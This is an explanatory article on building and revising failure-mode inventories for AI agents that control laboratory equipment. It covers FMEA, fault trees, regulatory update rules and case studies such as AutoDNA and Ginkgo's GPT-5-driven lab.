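# Failure-mode inventories for AI agents that operate laboratory equipment

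## How an AI agent runs laboratory equipment, and what a failure-mode inventory records

A failure-mode inventory lists the specific ways a system can go wrong, with the causes, effects and safeguards for each. Engineers keep such inventories for many kinds of machinery, and laboratories have begun to need them for AI agents. These are AI systems, here usually built on a language model, that choose and take actions towards a goal. An agent that controls a heater can ruin a sample or start a fire even when all the hardware is working, so the inventory has to cover the software and the model's decisions as well as the equipment.

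AI control of instruments is older than language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, credits the first case to Jan Żytkow and colleagues in 1990. Adam, a later robotic system, chose yeast experiments to discriminate between rival hypotheses, ran them and revised each hypothesis's probability. Its successor Eve applied a similar loop to early drug discovery, and King traces the self-driving laboratory to Eve. In such a laboratory, software chooses experiments, automated equipment carries them out, and the results determine what comes next, so a robot that repeats a fixed protocol does not qualify.

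A conventional control program contains a fixed set of commands, which an engineer can read in full. A language model instead writes new commands for each request, so nobody can read them all beforehand.

### One command, from the model to the vial

Suppose a chemist asks an agent to heat a vial to 60 °C. The vial holds a solution in ethanol and stands in a metal block on a hot plate, with a temperature probe in the liquid. The command then passes through these steps:

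1. The model turns the request into a structured call, such as `set_temperature(plate_2, 60)`. It may name the wrong plate.
2. The harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools, checks the call and passes it on. A check written only against the plate's own maximum, say 300 °C, would let a mistaken 160 °C through, although ethanol boils at 78 °C.
3. The driver, which translates commands for one particular instrument, converts the number into the plate's own code. If the plate counts in tenths of a degree and the driver sends 60 instead of 600, the target becomes 6 °C.
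4. The controller inside the plate compares the measured temperature with the target and switches the heater on or off. The heater's relay can stick closed, and then heating continues whatever the controller commands.
5. The sensor, here the probe, supplies the measured temperature. It can slip out of the vial and measure the air.
6. Heat passes through the block and the glass into the sample. If the stirrer has stalled, the liquid near the glass runs hotter than the liquid around the probe.
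7. The plate returns a readback, the value an instrument reports after a command, and the driver and harness carry it to the model. Some instruments return the target instead of the measurement. A readback of 60.0 then shows only that the command arrived.

In the first two of these failures, the plate heats exactly as commanded, but the command is wrong. The slipped probe is a different problem because the readback is the model's only information about the vial. In room-temperature air, the probe reads about 25 °C, and a model that receives this reading after ten minutes of heating may well raise the target.

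### How far agents now run laboratories

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University for experiments on DNA and RNA, uses AI agents for most of this chain. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes six of them. Four plan the chemistry by designing procedures, searching the literature, proposing improvements and keeping track of reagents. The other two handle the hardware. One, the Program Developer Agent, reads an instrument's technical documentation and divides what the instrument can do into "atomic services", small functions with plain-language descriptions. For example, a thermal cycler, which holds samples at programmed temperatures, becomes two services, `set_temp` and `start`. The Program Developer Agent also writes the control code, and the last agent schedules that code on free instruments,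 runs it and validates the results.

The code for a genetic sequence test at first omitted a reagent transfer, so thermal cyclers and fluorometers would have run on empty wells. The Program Developer Agent used the instrument descriptions to find and correct the omission. It also added a step to close the tube lids during incubation to prevent evaporation. Wu and colleagues present the correction as evidence that the instrument descriptions work, but they don't report how many flaws the agent missed, so it is hard to know how reliable the check is.

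AutoDNA's agents can also switch equipment during planning. When another experiment had already taken the heater, the Program Developer Agent rewrote a procedure to use a thermal cycler as a heater, which saved time. An inventory limited to the heater would not have covered that run.

The longest demonstration stored data in DNA and read it back correctly. The run took 162.9 hours and used 25 instruments for 9,365 hardware steps, and people stepped in only to refill reagents. The work has since appeared in *Nature*, and *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), a Chinese news report on the publication, gives 11,382 hardware operations for the full cycle. Rare failures matter in runs this long. If each of 9,365 steps had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9999^9365, or about 61%.

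Smith, Wong and colleagues gave GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, a narrower role at Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, they used it to look for cheaper recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in cell extract instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small wells. A validation schema, a set of software rules for permissible designs, checked the layout, controls, reagent volumes and stock. Other software turned each accepted design into instrument runs, using protocols that Ginkgo's staff had written. People prepared reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines. GPT-5 then used the measurements to design the next batch. After 480 plates and six months, the best recipe made the test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe.

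Two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the required 2 µL of base buffer to make room for other reagents, and the reactions exceeded their specified volume of 20 µL. In the other, its code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. Each well on that plate contained only glucose and ribose, and none produced protein.

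Two in 480 is a low rate, but it includes only the errors that got past the schema and that somebody later found. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed in each round because some failed validation. A laboratory with a weaker check would also need to know how often GPT-5 proposed something impossible, which this rate doesn't measure.

Other problems at Ginkgo had causes outside the model. Early replicates of the same recipe varied by more than 40%, and the staff changed several stock solutions to reduce precipitation and make dispensing more accurate. Incubation was planned for 20 hours but sometimes took 30 when the laboratory was busy. In the first three rounds, GPT-5 received protein yields but no record of actual incubation times or liquid-handling errors. Smith and colleagues added both in the fourth round. Until then, GPT-5 could have attributed the effect of a longer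 incubation to the recipe.

A person still has to clear some faults. At A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty precursor supply stops the work, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* The robots cannot always reset themselves, so a graduate student gets an alert, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely.

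The contents of a failure-mode inventory depend on how the work is divided between the model and people. An inventory for AutoDNA needs entries for faulty instrument code because the model writes that code. At Ginkgo, staff wrote the protocols, so the entries about the model cover bad designs and gaps in the schema.

### Hazard, failure mode, cause and effect

An inventory is of little use unless it distinguishes hazards, failure modes, causes and effects, which are often confused in everyday use. A hazard is a source of possible harm. In the vial example, the hot plate and the flammable ethanol are both hazards, even when everything works. A failure mode is a specific way in which a component, a step or a decision can go wrong, such as the probe measuring air instead of liquid. The cause might be a robot gripper that caught the probe's cable while lifting a neighbouring vial. The effect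 is that the controller receives a low temperature and keeps the heater on, the ethanol boils, and flammable vapour escapes.

The same event can be an effect or a cause, depending on the part under analysis. Continued heating is an effect of a probe failure but a cause of a vial failure, so each entry has to specify its part or step.

Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, a framework for modelling risk in autonomous robots, uses "hazard" more broadly, for any dangerous event, including faults and failures. He gives the example of an airbag, which can stay shut in a crash (failure on demand) or open when there has been no crash (a spurious trip). The consequences depend on the situation, since a spurious trip also distracts the driver if they are steering by hand.

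A hot plate's over-temperature cutout has two failure modes: it can fail to act while ethanol overheats, or it can switch off a plate that is working properly. A needless stop does little harm during a trial with water but may ruin an overnight synthesis. The inventory entry "cutout fails" is too vague to cover both modes.

### Working forward: failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst starts from each part or step and works out how it can fail and what would follow. For the probe, the analyst writes down "measures air instead of liquid", looks for causes, traces the effects as far as the vial and the room, and lists the existing safeguards. The analyst then does the same for the probe's other failure modes, such as a broken wire, before moving on to the next part.

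Analysts commonly give each entry three scores from 1 to 10. Severity rates how bad the effect would be, and occurrence rates how often the failure is likely to arise. Detection rates how hard it is to notice the failure in time, so a high detection score is bad news. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Suppose a team scores the displaced probe at 8 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 7 for detection, because the readback looks like that of a slow-warming vial. The RPN is 8 × 4 × 7 = 224, on a scale that runs to 1,000. The team then adds an interlock, a device or rule that blocks an action unless stated conditions hold. It cuts the power if the heater runs at full output for five minutes and the probe warms by less than 2 °C. If this lowers the detection score to 2, the RPN falls to 64. Severity stays at 8 because boiling ethanol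 is still as dangerous, and occurrence stays at 4 because the gripper can still catch the cable. The team can use the RPN to decide what to fix first, but it is not a probability, and multiplying such scores has known flaws.

FMEA covers single failures thoroughly but combinations of failures less well, because the analyst considers one failure mode at a time and usually assumes that everything else works.

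### Working backward: fault trees

A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works backward through the combinations of causes that could produce it. Two kinds of gate connect the events. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it happens, while the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do.

Take "the ethanol boils" as the unwanted event, and give the hot plate a separate cutout with its own sensor, which breaks the heater's power supply when the metal block passes 75 °C. The ethanol then boils only if the block overheats AND the cutout fails to act. The block overheats if any of these happens:

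- A: the agent sets a target far above 78 °C
- B: the probe slips out of the vial
- C: the heater's relay sticks closed

If D stands for "the cutout fails to act", the tree reduces to (A or B or C) and D. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic failures sufficient to cause the unwanted event. The minimal cut sets of this tree are {A, D}, {B, D} and {C, D}. {A, B, D} would also boil the ethanol, but it is not minimal because either {A, D} or {B, D} is enough.

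Now suppose that, to save money, someone connects the cutout to the probe in the vial instead of giving it its own sensor. A slipped probe then keeps the heater on and also stops the cutout from tripping. The expression becomes (A or B or C) and (D or B), which simplifies to B, or A and D, or C and D. The pair {B, D} has shrunk to {B}, so one loose probe is enough to cause the failure. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several safeguards they had assumed to be independent. Separate FMEA entries for the probe and the cutout could each look acceptable without showing this shared cause.

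Cut sets do not record the order of events, which sometimes matters. For example, a cutout that breaks after it has removed the power does no harm on that occasion. Partly for this reason, Gleirscher cites a method by Unanue and colleagues that derives minimal sequences of failures, though it requires a more complicated model. In practice, the failure modes from an FMEA become the basic events of the fault tree, and the tree shows which of them need a second safeguard.

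### Two records of the same hot plate

Many laboratories already keep a hazard register, which lists hazards and their controls. Staff review it at set intervals or after a recognised change. The table shows two invented entries for the hot plate above, one from a hazard register and one from a failure-mode inventory.

| | Hazard register | Failure-mode inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hot plate: surface up to 300 °C, flammable solvents nearby | Probe measures air instead of liquid |
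| Cause | Contact with the surface; overheating | Gripper catches the probe cable |
| Effect | Burns, fire | Heater stays on; ethanol boils; flammable vapour escapes |
| Safeguards | Fume cupboard, gloves, training, over-temperature cutout | Interlock on heater power and probe temperature; separate cutout |
| Rating | Medium risk | 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 |
| Evidence | Signed risk assessment | Fault injection: staff pulled the probe out on purpose, and the heater stopped after five minutes |
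| Next revision | Annual review, or a recognised change | Any related alarm or near miss; a new model, driver or gripper |

A newcomer can learn from the register entry what can hurt them and what to wear. The entry would stay the same if a language model replaced the person at the controls, unless someone recognised that the change needed a review. The inventory entry is narrower and takes more work to maintain, and a laboratory would need dozens for a single heating station, but it gives an engineer something to test.

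An inventory is dynamic if it is revised in response to operating evidence and system changes. "Dynamic inventory" is not a standardised term, so a laboratory may do this under another name, or use the term for an inventory it no longer updates. Gleirscher proposes a faster process, in which engineers fill in risk tables at design time and the robot continuously reassesses some of them as it runs. A robot can update the risk of a listed event this way, but it is usually people who add unlisted events, after something has gone wrong.

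The Ginkgo team made a small revision of this kind after the plate with too much liquid, changing the schema so that the same error could not recur. Smith and colleagues mention no corresponding change after the unit error.

Even the first revision depends on an accurate account of the event. Smith and colleagues attribute the excess volume to the overridden buffer and say they discovered both flawed plates after execution. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives a different account of what appears to be the same episode. It says GPT-5 specified a negative amount of water, and Ginkgo's technicians saw the problem and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume. The two accounts would produce different inventory entries. If the fault was found only after the run, detection failed and the schema needed a new check. If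 the technicians saw it beforehand, detection worked, and the missing safeguard was a rule about who may run a plate known to be wrong.

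## Hazard registers and the rules for updating them

The hot-plate register in the table above is due for review once a year or after a recognised change. The law requires many laboratories to follow a timetable like this. The rules differ in what they count as a change, which determines whether a laboratory must review the register when it replaces the model that runs its heater.

### What a laboratory has to write down

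A register usually lists each hazard with its location, the people at risk, the controls, the person responsible and the date of the next review. In the United States, the nearest legal equivalent is the chemical hygiene plan, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires of laboratories under *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* (29 CFR 1910.1450). The plan is a written programme of procedures, equipment, protective gear and work practices. It is broader than a register because it includes working methods, but its purpose is to protect employees from chemical health hazards. The risk of a robot arm crushing someone's hand therefore belongs in a different record, and laboratories don't have to record an agent's error that only ruins a sample.

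The employer must consider extra precautions for the most dangerous substances, such as carcinogens. OSHA's fact sheet on the rule, *Laboratory Safety Chemical Hygiene Plan (CHP)*, lists a designated work area, fume hoods or glove boxes, safe waste removal, and decontamination. The employer must also appoint a Chemical Hygiene Officer, an employee with the training or experience to give technical guidance on the plan. Under Baylor Scott and White Health's *Chemical Hygiene Plan*, which covers hospital laboratories, the officer maintains and revises the document, and the laboratory's medical director evaluates it every year. An officer chosen for knowledge of chemicals may not hear about a new driver or model unless somebody mentions it.

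According to the same OSHA fact sheet, the employer must review the plan's effectiveness at least annually and update it where necessary. The employer largely decides when an update is necessary, so a laboratory that switched models every two months could be on its sixth model by the annual review.

The rule covers workplaces that use relatively small quantities of hazardous chemicals outside production, in containers designed for one person to handle easily and safely. A laboratory where a robot moves these containers is still covered, because the criterion is the containers' design. The rule does not cover production work, and OSHA's interpretation letters generally exclude quality control laboratories, where staff run routine tests to support production.

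### Process safety management

A second US rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to processes that could cause a catastrophic fire, explosion or toxic release. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* gives the current text, as part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. Coverage depends mainly on quantity. For a flammable liquid such as ethanol, the threshold is 10,000 pounds in one location, with an exception for some storage tanks. That is about 5,700 litres of ethanol, far more than an ordinary lab bench holds.

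Some toxic gases have much lower thresholds, such as 100 pounds (about 45 kg) for phosgene and arsine. Separate cylinders count together if they are close enough to be involved in the same release. Laboratories are not on the list of exempt facilities, so a research site with a pilot plant or a large gas store could fall under the rule, but most laboratories with a few robots and a shelf of solvents do not.

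Employers under this rule must carry out a process hazard analysis. They can choose from several methods, including FMEA and fault trees, and the team must include somebody who knows the process and somebody who knows the method. The analysis has to consider earlier incidents, human factors and what happens if the controls fail. The employer then has to return to the paperwork on several occasions:

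- Before a change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, the time it needs and who authorises it. Engineers call this management of change.
- Within 48 hours of an incident that caused a catastrophic release, or could reasonably have caused one, the employer must start an investigation.
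- Every year, the employer must certify that the operating procedures are current and accurate.
- Every five years, a qualified team must update and revalidate the hazard analysis.

A record kept this way changes over time. The rule even has a small provision for learning from operating evidence, which requires employers to inspect and test equipment, including sensors, alarms and interlocks, more often if experience shows the need.

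The provisions leave gaps that matter for a failure-mode inventory. After a change, the employer must update the process safety information and the operating procedures if the change affects them. The management-of-change paragraph does not expressly add the hazard analysis to that list, so employers could leave the analysis unrevised for up to five years. Employers must investigate near misses, but only those that could have led to a catastrophe. If the probe slipped out of a vial and somebody switched off the heater in time, the rule would not require an investigation. The rule also does not require employers to revise failure rates from data, which some clinical laboratories do.

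### Machines that change after their sale

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, places its duties mainly on manufacturers. It will apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. In January 2026, industry groups used CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) to ask for more time to meet some of the requirements. The date has not changed, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a French briefing published in August, still gives it.

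A laboratory that builds a machine for its own use can be a manufacturer under the Regulation. The Regulation exempts machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". This exemption probably covers a rig that a chemistry group assembles for one project, but not a standard commercial robot arm or an automated line that a laboratory installs for ten years. The Regulation does not define "temporary", so cases in between are harder to settle.

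The manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment by setting the machine's limits, identifying its hazards, estimating and evaluating the risks, and then removing or reducing them. If several machines work together as one system, the assessment must include risks from their interaction. The gripper catching a probe cable would be such a risk, although neither the gripper nor the hot plate is faulty.

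The assessment must also include hazards that could arise during the machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", but only those the manufacturer could foresee when the machine went on the market. For example, the manufacturer of a robot arm that learns shorter routes between workstations would have to consider whether a shorter route could take a flask of solvent over a hot plate.

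Such a machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and its control system must prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The manufacturer must enable logging of safety software versions for five years and of data on safety-related decisions for one year. These logs would be useful to an engineer revising an inventory, but the Regulation requires them only to prove conformity to the authorities.

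The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a language model with fixed weights qualifies. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that even a model frozen after training does, since it evolved during training and the results appear in operation. This is not an official reading, and it would make the term cover nearly everything made with machine learning. An agent that saves new routines as it works fits the term more naturally, even if its weights never change. The European Commission has so far released only draft chapters of a guide to the Regulation and plans to publish the guide in the last quarter of 2026, according to IBF Solutions, another consultancy.

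The requirements for AI may also grow. In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's annex so that manufacturers would not face two overlapping sets of technical rules. The Commission must write the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, as EUROGIP explains.

Once a machine is in service, the main kind of change that matters is a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The new hazard or increased risk must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. According to FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a guide from a Dutch industry association, somebody must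 reassess the machine's conformity when such a change is made.

### Does a new model count as a change?

The agent that heats the vial of ethanol can change in several ways. The laboratory might move to a new version of the language model, or a chemist might edit the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. The agent might also save a skill, a routine it has written for later use, such as "to reach 60 °C sooner, set the plate to 90 °C for three minutes".

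Under the chemical hygiene plan, all three can wait for the annual review unless the employer decides that they require an earlier update. The other two rules are more specific, but neither mentions model versions, prompts or skills, so the answers below are interpretations. They assume that the process is large enough for the US rule to apply and that the machine is not exempt from the European rule.

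| Change | US process safety rule | EU Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | A change, unless the new version is a "replacement in kind" | Substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan for it and the extra risk requires the specified safeguards |
| Edited prompt | A change if it alters how people or machines run the process | Usually not substantial, because manufacturers expect users to give instructions |
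| Saved skill | A change in procedure, which needs review before use | Part of the original risk assessment if the manufacturer intended the agent to learn |

The phrase "replacement in kind" is hard to apply to the new model version. The US rule defines it as a replacement that satisfies the design specification, which works well for a temperature probe. If the old probe was accurate to half a degree and had a range up to 200 °C, a new one with the same accuracy and range needs no review.

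A language model rarely has a specification of this sort. If the laboratory's documents require only "a model that can call `set_temperature`", almost any new version satisfies them and needs no review. If they specify an exact version, every upgrade counts as a change. A laboratory could instead specify behaviour, for example that the model must handle 200 test requests without ever setting a target above 70 °C for ethanol. This is closer to the purpose of the rule, but it doesn't establish how the model will handle other requests. The laboratory must also know that there is a new version to test. When a supplier updates a hosted model without changing its name, the laboratory cannot review the change beforehand.

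Management of change assumes that a person proposes something and other people consider it before it takes effect, but an agent could save the 90 °C routine as a skill at three in the morning and use it five minutes later. The harness could hold every new skill until somebody approves it, which would satisfy the US rule but slow the laboratory down. *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop* (Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants at a workshop in Denver were already worried that human decisions cannot keep pace with modern instruments.

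The European approach avoids the wait because the control system has to block dangerous changes. But the manufacturer must know in advance which changes are dangerous. Setting a hot plate to 90 °C is harmless if the vial contains water but may boil ethanol, and the manufacturer cannot know which one a laboratory will use. The laboratory is therefore better placed than the manufacturer to write this rule.

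### Hazard studies adapted to AI

A prompt review does little good if the reviewers have no method for finding a model's errors. People who build self-driving laboratories accept that their safety practice needs work. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a preprint that compares these laboratories with self-driving cars, calls for safety to move to the forefront of the field's research as the machines take on more kinds of chemistry. It raises concerns about accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that the Denver workshop also identified comprehensive safety protocols as one of the field's unmet needs.

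In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) argues that engineers can adapt the risk assessment methods they already use. The slides come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace-safety regulator, which funded the work, but they carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily reflect HSE policy. The example is a self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory, so the results need some adjustment to apply to a laboratory.

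The first method is HAZOP (hazard and operability study). A team takes each part of a process and combines a quantity, such as temperature or flow, with guide words such as "more", "less" and "no". For "more temperature", the team asks what could overheat the vessel and what would happen as a result. Chambers adds guide words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". When the team applies "misinterpretation" to the vehicle's sensor input, for example, it finds that the vehicle might mistake a reflective floor for open space. At the heating station, the same word could help a team identify the risk that the agent misreads a displaced probe.

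Chambers also adapts FMECA, which is FMEA with a ranking of how critical each failure is. The vehicle's failure to interpret its surroundings scores 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 7 for detection, for an RPN of 315. An attack that feeds false data to the sensors has an RPN of 160 (10 × 2 × 8). A route-planning failure ranks slightly higher, at 168, even though its listed effects are poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys, while the attack could hide a real obstacle. The new failure modes are useful, but the old scoring can still rank them strangely.

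The most revealing worksheet uses layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. This method multiplies how often a dangerous event begins by the probability that each safeguard fails to stop it. In one scenario, the vehicle makes a navigation error that could end in a collision about once in ten years. A built-in anomaly detector fails to respond one time in ten, as does a remote operator. A separate laser-based system fails one time in a hundred, and an emergency stop button, which a person has to press, one time in ten. The calculation is

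0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 collisions a year

or one in a million years, compared with a target of one in 100,000.

This result holds only if the safeguards fail independently. Chambers notes that the anomaly detector and the main AI might fail together if their developers trained them on similar data, but the calculation still treats their failures as independent. Without the detector, the expected rate rises to one in 100,000 years, which only just meets the target. The remote override and the stop button also both depend on an attentive person. If nobody is watching, neither works, and the rate becomes one in 10,000 years, ten times the target, even with the detector working. This could easily happen in a self-driving laboratory that runs overnight.

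The case study is fairly thin support for the adapted methods, though Chambers describes it as practical evidence. The worksheets are conceptual, the assessment leaves out hardware faults, and the slides include no comparison with an ordinary HAZOP of the same vehicle. The slides show that an engineer can fill in the forms for an AI system and get sensible entries, but not whether those entries would prevent more accidents.

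The slides recommend replacing one-off assessments with reassessment throughout a system's life, with defined triggers. They also warn that both periodic and trigger-based reviews can miss risks that change over time. The main worry is concept drift, in which working conditions gradually move away from those the model learned from. For example, if a camera checks the liquid level in each vial and its lens slowly clouds over, the readings get a little worse every week, but no single event prompts a change request. Chambers recommends software that detects drift as it happens, and adds that engineers still have to develop suitable methods for monitoring it.

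## Failure mode and effects analysis of a robotic chemistry system

Chambers worked through FMEA for a hypothetical vehicle. More than twenty years earlier, a French group had applied the method to a working chemistry robot. *To robotize chemistry laboratories* (Christophe, Chapelant and colleagues, 2002) includes part of the resulting table. The robot ran one fixed procedure and made no decisions, so the analysis doesn't cover a model's errors. But the equipment, an arm that carries small vessels between a balance and other stations, is much like what AI agents now control.

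### The 2002 synthesis

The group automated the synthesis of one compound, a hydroxamic acid. They translated the chemist's recipe into a grafcet, a diagram that breaks a process into a sequence of steps. The arm carried each reactor from station to station for weighing, cooling, filtering, washing and drying. Powders flow erratically and pick up static charge, so staff dissolved most of the solid reactants by hand. One reactant did not dissolve well enough, so the group built a powder conveyor to drop it into a reactor on the balance.

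A single failed movement could stop the whole sequence. To find such failures in advance, Christophe and colleagues considered the two most common methods, FMEA and the "failure cause tree", which appears to be another name for the fault tree. They chose FMEA because it let them go through the system step by step and check that no single failure would ruin a whole task. They also thought it suited a system of many simple devices that have little effect on one another.

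A balance and a drying bed can reasonably be treated as independent of each other, but every station depends on the same arm. If the arm's position drifts, several stations can fail together, which FMEA tends to miss.

The group divided the system into data processing, the arm and the "peri-robotic devices", meaning the stations around the arm. They treated each device as a subsystem and gave each cause of failure its own line, which listed its effects on the device and on the whole system and any existing way to compensate for it. They scored each cause for severity, from 1 (no damage) to 4 (loss of every synthesis under way), and for probability, from 1 to 5, but did not score detection.

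The paper prints three lines as an example, all for the weighing system. None of them has any compensation.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Gravity | Probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance does not detect the reactor | Large error in the robot's position | Reactor falls over in the balance; program stops | 4 | 1 | 41 |
| Balance does not detect the reactor | Balance is out of position | Reactor falls over in the balance; program stops | 4 | 1 | 41 |
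| Fault in the serial link to the balance | Unknown | Program does not start | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The risk column puts the two scores side by side instead of multiplying them into an RPN, so 41 means a gravity of 4 and a probability of 1. Sorting by this code puts the most serious failures first, with the fallen reactor well above the communication fault. Multiplying the scores would have given 4 for the reactor and 3 for the communication fault, which hardly separates them.

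Christophe and colleagues report that the analysis helped them reduce failures, "often in a very simple way", but they don't name any corrections or give failure rates from before and after. This makes it hard to tell how much the FMEA improved the robot.

The analysis also had gaps in its scope. The group dropped the top two levels of the usual gravity scale, which cover damage to the whole establishment, so a fire would have had no level of its own. They excluded human error because automation reduces it, but people still prepared the solutions, and a wrongly prepared solution could have passed through every station without any device failing.

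The robot completed six experiments, with a yield of 66%. Product purity varied, which the paper attributes to a filter that clogged because it had not been changed. This failure is hard to place on the paper's gravity scale because the run finished and no reactor was lost, but the product was worse.

### Three rows for an agent

The next table adds three rows to the FMEA for a case in which an agent controls the same stations. The rows and their scores are invented for illustration. The scores use the usual scales from 1 to 10 and assume that the listed safeguards are in place.

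| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Safeguard | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit in a volume | Agent means 240 µL of triethylamine, but the driver reads 240 mL | Reactor overflows; flammable liquid reaches a heater | Harness requires a unit in every call and rejects volumes larger than the space left in the vessel | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Outdated belief about the deck | A technician leaves a reactor on the balance after clearing a fault, and the agent relies on an older record | Arm puts a second reactor on top of it; both fall over | Camera scan of the deck after every logged intervention | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
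| Error saved in a reusable skill | Agent shortens a settling time from three minutes to one because this worked with one solvent | With other solvents, product goes into the waste in every run that uses the skill | A person approves new skills; monthly test with a known mixture | 6 | 4 | 7 | 168 |

The error in the wrong-unit row resembles the one at Ginkgo, which produced a useless plate. Its occurrence and detection scores are low only because the harness rejects numbers without units and checks the vessel's capacity.

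In the deck row, no component is broken. The arm goes where the agent sends it, and the agent's plan would work if the balance were empty. An analyst who lists only broken parts would miss this failure. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals with it more directly by looking for control actions that are unsafe in context. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 machine-learning practitioners about using FMEA and STPA to manage social and ethical risks. It describes FMEA as dividing a system into parts, while STPA models the control and feedback loops between them. For the command "place the reactor on the balance", an STPA team would consider what happens if the agent gives it at the wrong time, gives it incorrectly or fails to give it, and the occupied balance should come up early.

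The skill row is harder to score because occurrence could mean either how often the agent saves a faulty skill or how often a faulty skill runs. An agent might save one only once a year but use it every day. For the same failure, a team that counts saves could correctly score occurrence at 2, for an RPN of 84, while a team that counts runs could correctly score it at 9, for an RPN of 378.

Using an agent also changes the rows from 2002. When a reactor fell over in the balance, the old program stopped. An agent might retry the placement after the stop, and the arm would then push a second vessel into the spilled one. The effects column therefore has to include what the agent may do after it receives the error message.

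### Why the RPN can mislead

In the table above, the wrong unit could start a fire, but its RPN of 40 is lower than the 64 for two toppled reactors, so a team working down the list by RPN would deal with the toppled reactors first. The low score is partly justified, because the harness should nearly always catch the wrong unit. But a team can't tell from the RPN alone that a fire is possible, or that the low risk depends on one software check.

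In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, Bright, Foster and colleagues (2022) describe a similar case at a cancer centre in North Carolina, involving a treatment in which cameras track the patient's position during a held breath. Three of the four failure modes with severity scores above 7 could have led to treatment with the wrong patient's data, yet their RPNs were only 59 to 77, below the cutoff of 92 that the team had considered. The team examined them anyway because it had decided to look at every failure with a severity above 7. It then set them aside because existing checks or recent changes already dealt with them. A severity rule of this kind is easy to add to an inventory.

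The arithmetic has a deeper problem. Severity, occurrence and detection are ordinal scales, which put things in order without fixing the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nothing makes it twice as bad, so multiplying it by another score has no clear meaning. Bowles (2003), in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis*, called the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, set out the main objections:

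- The scale runs from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 of those numbers can occur. The highest is 1,000 and the next is 900, so equal gaps between RPNs don't represent equal differences in risk.
- Very different failures can have the same RPN. There are 24 combinations of scores that give 120, for example.
- A small change in one score can have a large or a small effect, depending on the other two. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do 8, 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point takes the RPN to 256 in the first case but only to 216 in the second.

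The last of these objections matters because people often disagree by a single point. Teams also use the RPN to compare improvements, but it doesn't account for their cost. Cutting severity by two points may require a different solvent, while the same cut in detection may require only a cheap sensor.

### Action Priority

The car industry's best-known FMEA handbook no longer uses the RPN. In their joint 2019 edition, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade association, and VDA, the German car industry's association, replaced it with Action Priority, a table that assigns each of the 1,000 possible combinations of scores a high, medium or low priority. According to slides introducing the change (AIAG and VDA, 2019), the table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. SAE International (2021) later added the method to its own FMEA standard.

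For a high priority, the team must either improve the controls or document why the current ones are good enough, as the software company Relyence explains in *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*. These steps are recommended for a medium priority and optional for a low one. According to a correction sheet for AIAG and VDA's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2020), the priority stays the same if the team takes no action.

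Action Priority can rank the most severe failure below a less severe one. If the laboratory's scales matched the handbook's, the wrong-unit and deck rows would both have a low priority, and the skill row a medium one. The wrong unit could cause a fire, but it ranks low because it is rare and easy to catch. If somebody removed the capacity check, and the detection score for the wrong unit rose from 2 to 7, its RPN would rise to 140, still below the 168 for the faulty skill. Its Action Priority would rise to high, which seems closer to what a laboratory would want.

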